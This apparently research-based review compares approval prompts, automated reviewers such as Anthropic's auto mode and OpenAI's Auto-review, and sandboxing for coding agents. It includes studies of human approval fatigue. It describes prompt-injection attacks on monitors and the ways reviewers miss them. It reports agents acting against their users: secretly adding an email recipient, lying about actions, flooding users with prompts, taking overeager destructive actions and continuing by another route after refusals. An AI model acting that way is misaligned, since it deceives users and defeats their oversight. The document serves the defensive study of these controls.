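| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless near misses refused |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
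| The trusted card | 98% | 16% |

In one of the attacks, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a second recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. Reading the description more carefully would not have helped, because it gave no sign of the second recipient.

Most of the false refusals happened because the researchers had put placeholders where real message text would go. Of the 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 cited a placeholder as a problem. Without those 88, the false refusal rate would be about 2%. The test items were also few and made by hand, so the 98% may not hold for a real stream of requests.

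Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers instead of people in all their tests, and had to assume how those approvers would behave. They replayed 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, with the agent lying about what it was doing. When the approver compared the display with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% with the trusted card. When the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either display. Removing the explanation from the card reduced this to 5%.

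In the experiments, approving on a separate phone gave no measurable advantage over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. However, none of the experiments let the attacker tamper with that computer's display. A coding agent that runs commands on a laptop with the user's full rights might be able to tamper with the display, and approving on a phone would then be safer.

In one scenario, the agent tried to reuse an earlier approval for a different recipient. When the gate offered allow-rules, the attack's success rate fell from 20% to zero against a simulated user who read the prompts but sometimes missed details. Against a simulated user who approved 30% of prompts without reading them, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval of a rule also covered the later calls.

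Even a well-built approval gate didn't stop an agent that flooded the user with requests. With no limit on requests, this always succeeded against the simulated user who sometimes missed details. Limits reduced the success rate to between 45% and 60%.

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated users who became more likely to approve with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when users never had to approve anything, 35% when they had to approve every action, and 31% when they had to approve only payment amounts and new payees. Under this last policy, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer required approval. Both the percentages and the ranking of the policies changed when the researchers varied how quickly the simulated users tired.

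## What approval prompts cost, and how many dangerous commands people catch

An approval gate takes up real users' time, unlike simulated users', because the agent stops until they answer. Real users may also become less attentive as prompts accumulate, which would lower $c$, the probability that a person refuses a harmful call. Some users respond by switching the gate off, which sets $h$, the probability that the gate holds the call, to zero.

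### Time and interruption

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, and 33.2 seconds with a prompt that also repeated the user's original instruction and linked the action to earlier steps.

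At those speeds, reviewing every call in the 40-call session described earlier would take the user about 11 or 22 minutes, and reviewing only the 8 executions would take about 2 or 4 minutes. These figures are rough because the volunteers had nothing to do except judge requests. A developer at work might answer faster, but would also lose time getting back to other work. If the developer has left the desk, the agent does nothing until they return and answer.

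The number of prompts depends heavily on the product. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents the same 112 small file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. Codex needed the user 0.4 times per task on average, Claude Code 0.9, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. Codex needed few approvals because it tried each command in a sandbox first and prompted only when the sandbox blocked it. The test program chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so a user who answered each prompt individually would see more prompts.

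For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee thought approval prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Prompts may explain part of that difference, but the developers who adopted auto mode may also have already been the heaviest users of agents.

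### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

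Anthropic also tested auto mode's reviewer on the same 1,053 commands. People refused 143 of them, and the reviewer blocked 937. Anthropic published these totals and the counts for both kinds of disagreement between person and reviewer. The remaining cells follow by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
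| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone. People did worst on the commands that the reviewer allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. They refused about 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked.

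People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

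### Paid testers and developers at work

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The doubts concern the study's design and funding. Anthropic commissioned it and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Willison accepted that people who must constantly click "OK" won't behave safely, but noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, especially about prompt injection.

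The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands blocked in the same sessions, which readers need to interpret the 89%. The tested commands were also "clearly dangerous". People and the reviewer would probably both catch fewer planted setup steps that resemble ordinary documentation.

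The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews earlier laboratory studies of warnings that a browser could not verify a website's identity. In one, 53% of all participants continued past the warning, but only 36% of those logging in with their own bank details did. In another, 80% continued past a Firefox warning, and more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. When Akhawe and Felt measured a similar Firefox warning in everyday use, the rate was 33%.

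This kind of bias could make 13.6% far too low an estimate for developers at work. But even if the test environment cut people's catch rate to a third of normal, their normal rate would be about 41%, less than half of the reviewer's. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, over three times the testers' rate. However, half the requests they saw were unsafe, and each volunteer judged only 12 after two for practice. A developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one, while thinking about something else.

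### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. The approval rate can't show that by itself, because nearly all the prompts are for harmless commands, which a careful user would approve too.

Suppose a share $d$ of prompts is dangerous. If users refuse a share $f$ of the harmless ones and a share $c$ of the dangerous ones, they approve

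$$(1-d)(1-f) + d(1-c)$$

of all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and users refuse 3% of harmless ones, a user who catches every dangerous command approves 96.9% of prompts. A user who catches none approves 97.0%. The approval rate is almost the same, although one user is perfectly safe and the other has no protection at all.

Anthropic compares the 97% with plans, which users reject 39% of the time, so users don't approve everything. But a plan contains many choices the user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different approach. A single test command gives the user much less to disagree with. The testers' 13.6% is better evidence of inattention, because every approval there was a mistake.

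### Browser warnings

Security researchers had the same argument about browser warnings long before coding agents existed. Many concluded from laboratory studies that users ignore warnings regardless of the wording. Akhawe and Felt checked this against more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing in 2013. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

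| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fraudulent copy (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's identity can't be verified (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most users heeded five of the six warnings. The range from 7.2% to 70.2% reflects different dangers as well as different designs. Among warnings about the same danger, the largest gap is 37 points, between the two SSL warnings. Firefox's warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman. But Chrome didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so its users didn't have to click past the same warning on every visit.

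Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people from bypassing warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once whether to proceed, then click as often as necessary. If so, adding an "are you sure?" to an approval prompt would do little to change what people approve.

Their data are also consistent with fatigue. In Chrome, users clicked through the most common kind of SSL error 81.8% of the time and the rarer expired-certificate error 57.4% of the time. They also clicked through the common one faster. Almost half of the people who clicked through any SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, a tenth of the time Hossain's volunteers spent on a conventional prompt.

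Approval prompts resemble the SSL warnings more than the malware warnings. Nearly every malware warning was correct, but SSL warnings often appeared for honest sites that were badly configured. A coding agent's prompt similarly appears for every command of a given type, dangerous or not. Technical skill may not help much. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt assume to be more skilled, clicked through several of the warnings more often than other users.

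### Code reviewers who became more lenient

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a change of habit over months, rather than fatigue within one session. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an early and a late period, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

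The reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, since a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent could approve more while still inspecting as closely. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the researchers didn't directly measure whether the code improved.

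The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the rise in approvals. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. But that comparison can't show whether reviewers got used to approving the agents' work or the agents got better. When the data was split by product, the rise was statistically clear only for GitHub Copilot, which had by far the most reviewers.

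Code review also differs from answering prompts to approve commands, because a reviewer sees the whole change, can take hours over it, and has no agent waiting. Even the most experienced reviewers in the study approved fewer than half of the pull requests. The study gives some reason to expect that scrutiny of agents declines with experience, but no estimate of how many dangerous commands an experienced user would miss.

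### How developers describe their attention

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered the permission questions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

The 47.7% is hard to reconcile with testers catching only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two groups are different, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are. They may also read some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. But 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, which is how planted text reaches the model.

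Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't establish why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

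Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage records that Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite. These records suggest that some of their attention moves from approval prompts to watching the agent work. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it offers less protection against an attack, which may need only one command.

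### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. They found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both.

One uninformative prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show what code it will run. Others contained long, compressed shell scripts that few people could interpret at a glance. Zhong and colleagues also built 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as one that formats code, secretly destroyed files. Codex prompted the user before running these commands outside its sandbox, but the prompts didn't indicate that files would be destroyed.

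These counts can't show how often approval fails, because people don't publish reports about sessions that went well. Most of the 290 weren't attacks. Only 21 involved prompt injection, while 130 involved a model that took the wrong action by itself.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people do with more information. They split 80 volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different approval prompt. The table shows how often each group refused unsafe and harmless requests, and the median time per decision.

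| What the prompt showed | Unsafe refused | Harmless refused | Seconds |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 |

The gain from the first row to the last is large, but decisions took twice as long, and volunteers found the two fullest prompts much more demanding. Users who face dozens of prompts a day might stop reading them sooner. With 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The arrangement also relied on software that had correctly traced where each file came from, and even with that information, people in the last group approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

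### Users who switch the gate off

Many users no longer see a prompt for most shell commands. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are almost as broad, covering a whole programming language, such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a shell allow-rule has one that would let an attacker's code run without a prompt.

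Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. It found that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed altogether, so $h$ is zero in those sessions.

Some users remove a protection for one job and forget to restore it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also found that users may turn off a sandbox when it keeps blocking legitimate work and the agent keeps asking to run outside it.

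An allow-rule may not reflect what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval can come from fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. A user who clicks "don't ask again" at the fiftieth prompt may just want the prompts to stop, without having decided that the command is safe.

Asking users to write careful rules in advance hasn't worked well so far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that went beyond its instructions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the 113 participants' rules blocked less of this overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted for decisions,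 and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

### Three approvals in a row

An attack that needs several approved steps gives the user several chances to stop it. If the user catches each step with probability $c$, independently of the others, a chain of three gets through with probability

$$(1-c)^3$$

| Chance of catching each step | Source of the figure | Chance that all three pass |
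| ---: | :--- | ---: |
| 45% | Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 17% |
| 17% | Paid testers, early in a session | 57% |
| 13.6% | Paid testers, overall | 64% |
| 5% | Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | 86% |

At the testers' overall rate, requiring three approvals would stop about a third of attacks, compared with 13.6% for one. After 50 prompts, requiring three would stop about one in seven.

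A user's answers to the three prompts are probably not independent, mainly because the same person gives all of them. Suppose 13.6% of users read every prompt and the rest read none. The readers would stop the chain at the first step and everyone else would approve every step, so the chain would pass 86.4% of the time however many approvals it needed. Real users fall somewhere between these extremes. If some users are more attentive than others, and nothing else links each user's answers, the chain passes more often than the 64% in the table.

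The early steps of a chain may also look entirely normal, whereas the testers' rate comes from clearly dangerous commands. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. If users refuse each of two ordinary-looking steps 3% of the time, as they do with Claude Code's prompts in general, and refuse the last step 13.6% of the time, they approve the whole chain about 81% of the time.

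A second odd request may make a user suspicious even if they approved the first. Most of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check unexpected requests more carefully.

The calculation also assumes that one refusal ends the attack. In an interview, one practitioner described refusing several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

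## Automated reviewers and fewer prompts

An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. It answers within seconds, so the agent can keep working while the user does something else. In the formula for an approval gate, the reviewer's chance $r$ of blocking a harmful call replaces $c$, the user's chance of refusing one. The harmful call then runs with probability

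$$p\,(1 - hr)$$

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. For less obvious commands, $r$ depends on the information the reviewer receives, and $h$ depends on which calls go to it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode so that many calls never reach the reviewer. When the agent requests a call, the harness works through these steps:

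1. **Safe tools.** The harness runs the call immediately if the tool can't change anything, as with file reads and text searches, or if one of the user's narrow allow-rules covers it.
2. **Project edits.** It also runs any write or edit inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review those changes through version control, which records each change to the code.
3. **Quick check.** All other calls go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. These include shell commands, web fetches and file operations outside the project. The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
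4. **Careful check.** If the quick answer is to block, the model receives the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. **Outcome.** An allowed call runs. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way around the block.

After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and prompts a person. If a script started Claude Code and nobody is there to respond, the harness ends the session.

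The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results, which could contain planted instructions, and the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

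A separate check scans files, web pages and command output before they enter the agent's context window. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the check adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.

By default, the classifier should block actions such as destroying data, sending it to external destinations, weakening security settings and running code from external repositories. It should also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

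### Code that the agent writes and then runs

In the library upgrade example, auto mode lets the agent read the library's files and edit the project without classifier review. The classifier therefore has to catch an attack when the agent tries to run something.

Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what a command will do, whatever its text looks like. If the agent writes a payload (harmful code) to a file and then runs the file, the classifier judges the payload, which it can read in the earlier write call. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier treats them as one action.

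Auto mode suspends allow-rules that permit arbitrary code, which would otherwise let commands run at the first step without reaching the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had such a rule, so suspending them could raise $h$ considerably.

This design has a gap when the agent runs code it didn't write. If a third-party library already contains harmful code, that code doesn't appear in any tool call, and the classifier may receive only the command `npm test`.

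Some agents hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions as if a user had written them, so everything in them would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, and reviews everything the subagent did before its results go back. If the classifier finds a problem in this review, the main agent gets the results with a warning attached.

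### Error rates in March 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three test sets: ordinary tool calls by its employees, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and artificial attempts to steal data. The table gives the error rates, with approximate counts in brackets.

| Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary calls blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% (850) | 0.4% (40) |
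| Overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% (3) | 17% (9) |
| Data thefts missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

The careful check removed about 810 of the 850 false blocks, but it let through about 6 more overeager actions and 39 more thefts. According to Anthropic, the agent has to retry once after each remaining false block and usually finds another way to continue.

The 17% is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and those that people missed may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

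When dangerous calls are rare, even a classifier with a low rate of false blocks can block more safe calls than dangerous ones. Suppose one call in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. In 10,000 calls, it would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40, so only about one block in six would be right. A user who looked through the blocked calls might conclude that the classifier was usually wrong.

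In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic couldn't find a change to the instructions that fixed this without making results worse overall. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

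### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested a later version of auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, Apollo gave Anthropic attacks that had worked in the two-week project, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, before the agent uploads code, the classifier now receives information about whether the destination is public or private. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives information about what work is at risk.

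Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to make its improvements, so it may be too flattering. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported changes would bring that rate down to

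$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 0.078$$

or about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, though Anthropic doesn't publish the rate for the unseen set separately. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither 7% nor 8% is an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the seriousness of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

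A rating of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, the flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

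People also choose a mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work where mistakes can be serious. The comparison therefore can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

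### Rollout

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Enterprise customers and developers who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API still had to turn it on. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched.

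By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide. Manual mode remained the default for sessions started by scripts, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and the configuration for US health-privacy rules.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block.

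### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear goal but vague limits, such as which resources the agent could change. The 128 prompts led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

About 93 of the 253 actions were project edits, which don't go to the classifier. Of the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. Their result shows that a reviewer can do poorly when a request, such as "get the project working again", doesn't set clear limits. It doesn't estimate everyday performance, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

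Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested harmless-looking commands that run harmful code. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a project tool that also secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. Auto mode also blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless twins.

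The agent in this test was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures apply to auto mode's design, not to the product Anthropic ships. A better classifier model would face the same difficulty, because it can't distinguish a dangerous task from its twin if the request and command are identical and the tool's code isn't in the transcript.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

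OpenAI released Auto-review, an automated reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without review. When a command needs access outside the sandbox, for example to use the network, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it.

This reviewer receives more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. Codex stops the agent after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one of the denied actions for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it.

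Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
| :--- | ---: |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped for the user | 3 |

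Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, compared with 3 times under Auto-review.

On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases in which the attacker tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the prompt injection figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to deny, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

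The developer ran those tests on its own product. Trębacz and colleagues also report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

### A model guarding a model

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another creates a circular dependency, since text that misleads the agent may also mislead its reviewer. They accept that a model can judge narrow, well-structured cases. But they cite evidence that such judges quickly lose accuracy on cases unlike those in their training, and they think the most important security decisions involve unfamiliar cases like these.

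Anthropic replies that auto mode's classifier never sees tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to. The classifier hasn't seen the file, so the instructions in it can't reach the classifier. It also doesn't need to see the file, because sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned goes against the user's request, whatever prompted it.

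This reply works against text that addresses the reviewer directly, but the reviewer still isn't independent of the agent, because it judges tool calls that the agent wrote after reading the planted text. Anthropic accepts that an instruction that takes over the agent has some chance of getting past the classifier too, so it added the check on what the agent reads. That check has to read the planted text itself, so the objection applies to it in full.

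If planted text misleads the agent 1% of the time and the classifier misses 5.7% of data thefts, about one attack in 1,750 would succeed, provided the classifier catches the attacks that misled the agent as often as it catches data thefts in general. An attack that makes a harmful step look like a normal part of the task could be more likely to get past both models.

The AI Now Institute reported in July 2026 that repository content could mislead the automatic approval modes of two products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

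Withholding tool results also deprives the reviewer of useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, auto mode's classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can check, but only by reading text that an attacker may have written. In the Trajectory Labs test, some attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none against Claude Code in auto mode. The agents also ran on different models, so we can't tell from this test which design is better.

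Wang and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved because some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, such as whether a branch still matters to a colleague. An automated reviewer can't work these out from a conversation that doesn't mention them, even if nobody could mislead it. Anthropic's own error analysis fits this argument, since most of the misses examined involved a wrong guess about what the user had agreed to.

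This is a reason to ask a person to approve certain actions, but not every command. Wang and colleagues propose research on systems in which a model filters the easy cases and a person judges the rest. Some companies already do something similar. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck.

### Asking only at the sandbox boundary

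After reading Anthropic's claims for auto mode, Willison said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox removes some of that access, and it can also reduce the number of prompts without relying on a model's judgment. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs a person's approval only to act outside it. Codex works this way by default, with the network turned off and access typically limited to the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

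In OpenAI's sample, 7.2% of actions crossed the boundary. Allow-rules leave far more prompts. *Aegis OS* (2026), which proposes a different system for running coding agents, examines 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions. The allow-rules in its comparison approve project edits and simple commands such as `npm test`, but not combined commands or deletions. They would have prompted the user for 28.54% of the calls, about 154 times per session.

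Hossain's volunteers took 16.3 seconds for a conventional prompt. At that rate, a user would spend about 13 hours on prompts for 10,000 actions with the allow-rules and a little over 3 hours with the sandbox boundary. The two samples come from different people doing different work, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Neither the user nor Auto-review checks what the agent does inside the sandbox, where a misled agent can still damage the project. The sandbox also has to suit the work. Zhong and colleagues found that a poorly suited sandbox contributed to 41 of their 290 reports of damaged or leaked files. For example, sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors.

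If too many routine actions need approval, OpenAI recommends allowing the specific folder or command that the work requires. It warns that broader rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`, often remove the boundary.

### Changes that the user can undo

Zhong and colleagues take a different approach with YoloFS, a Linux file system that makes an agent's changes reversible. The agent appears to change the user's files, but YoloFS keeps the changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again.

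Undoing a change doesn't help once the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a protected file, and the prompt names the file. The user doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar command, because a request to open a login key is suspicious whichever command caused it.

Zhong and colleagues tried YoloFS with Claude Code on their 11 small projects in which an ordinary command secretly destroyed files. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent accepted the damage as part of the task, but the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other.

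On the 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of prompts per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the same as for Codex with its sandbox.

In these tests, a program answered the prompts in place of real users, and nobody measured how many harmful changes a person would catch in the final review. That review could bring back approval fatigue in another form, since one decision may cover hundreds of changed files.

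Wu, Chen and colleagues found that agents don't always undo their own damage. An agent using YoloFS restored an earlier snapshot in 66 of their 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of all the tasks ended in harm. The harm figure appears to leave out the final review, in which a person could still have rejected the changes. The study also used a different model from the one Zhong and colleagues tested.

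Their own system, Caper, combines reversible changes with an automated reviewer. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what the command does, including which files it changes and whether it tries to use the network. A separate model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

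The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended in harm and the percentage of harmless twins in which the reviewer blocked the command. SABER has 682 tasks, including planted instructions, agents' own mistakes and dangerous requests. The "hidden harm" tasks are the 102 described above. In "Caper in Claude Code", Caper replaces auto mode's classifier and everything else stays the same.

| System | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
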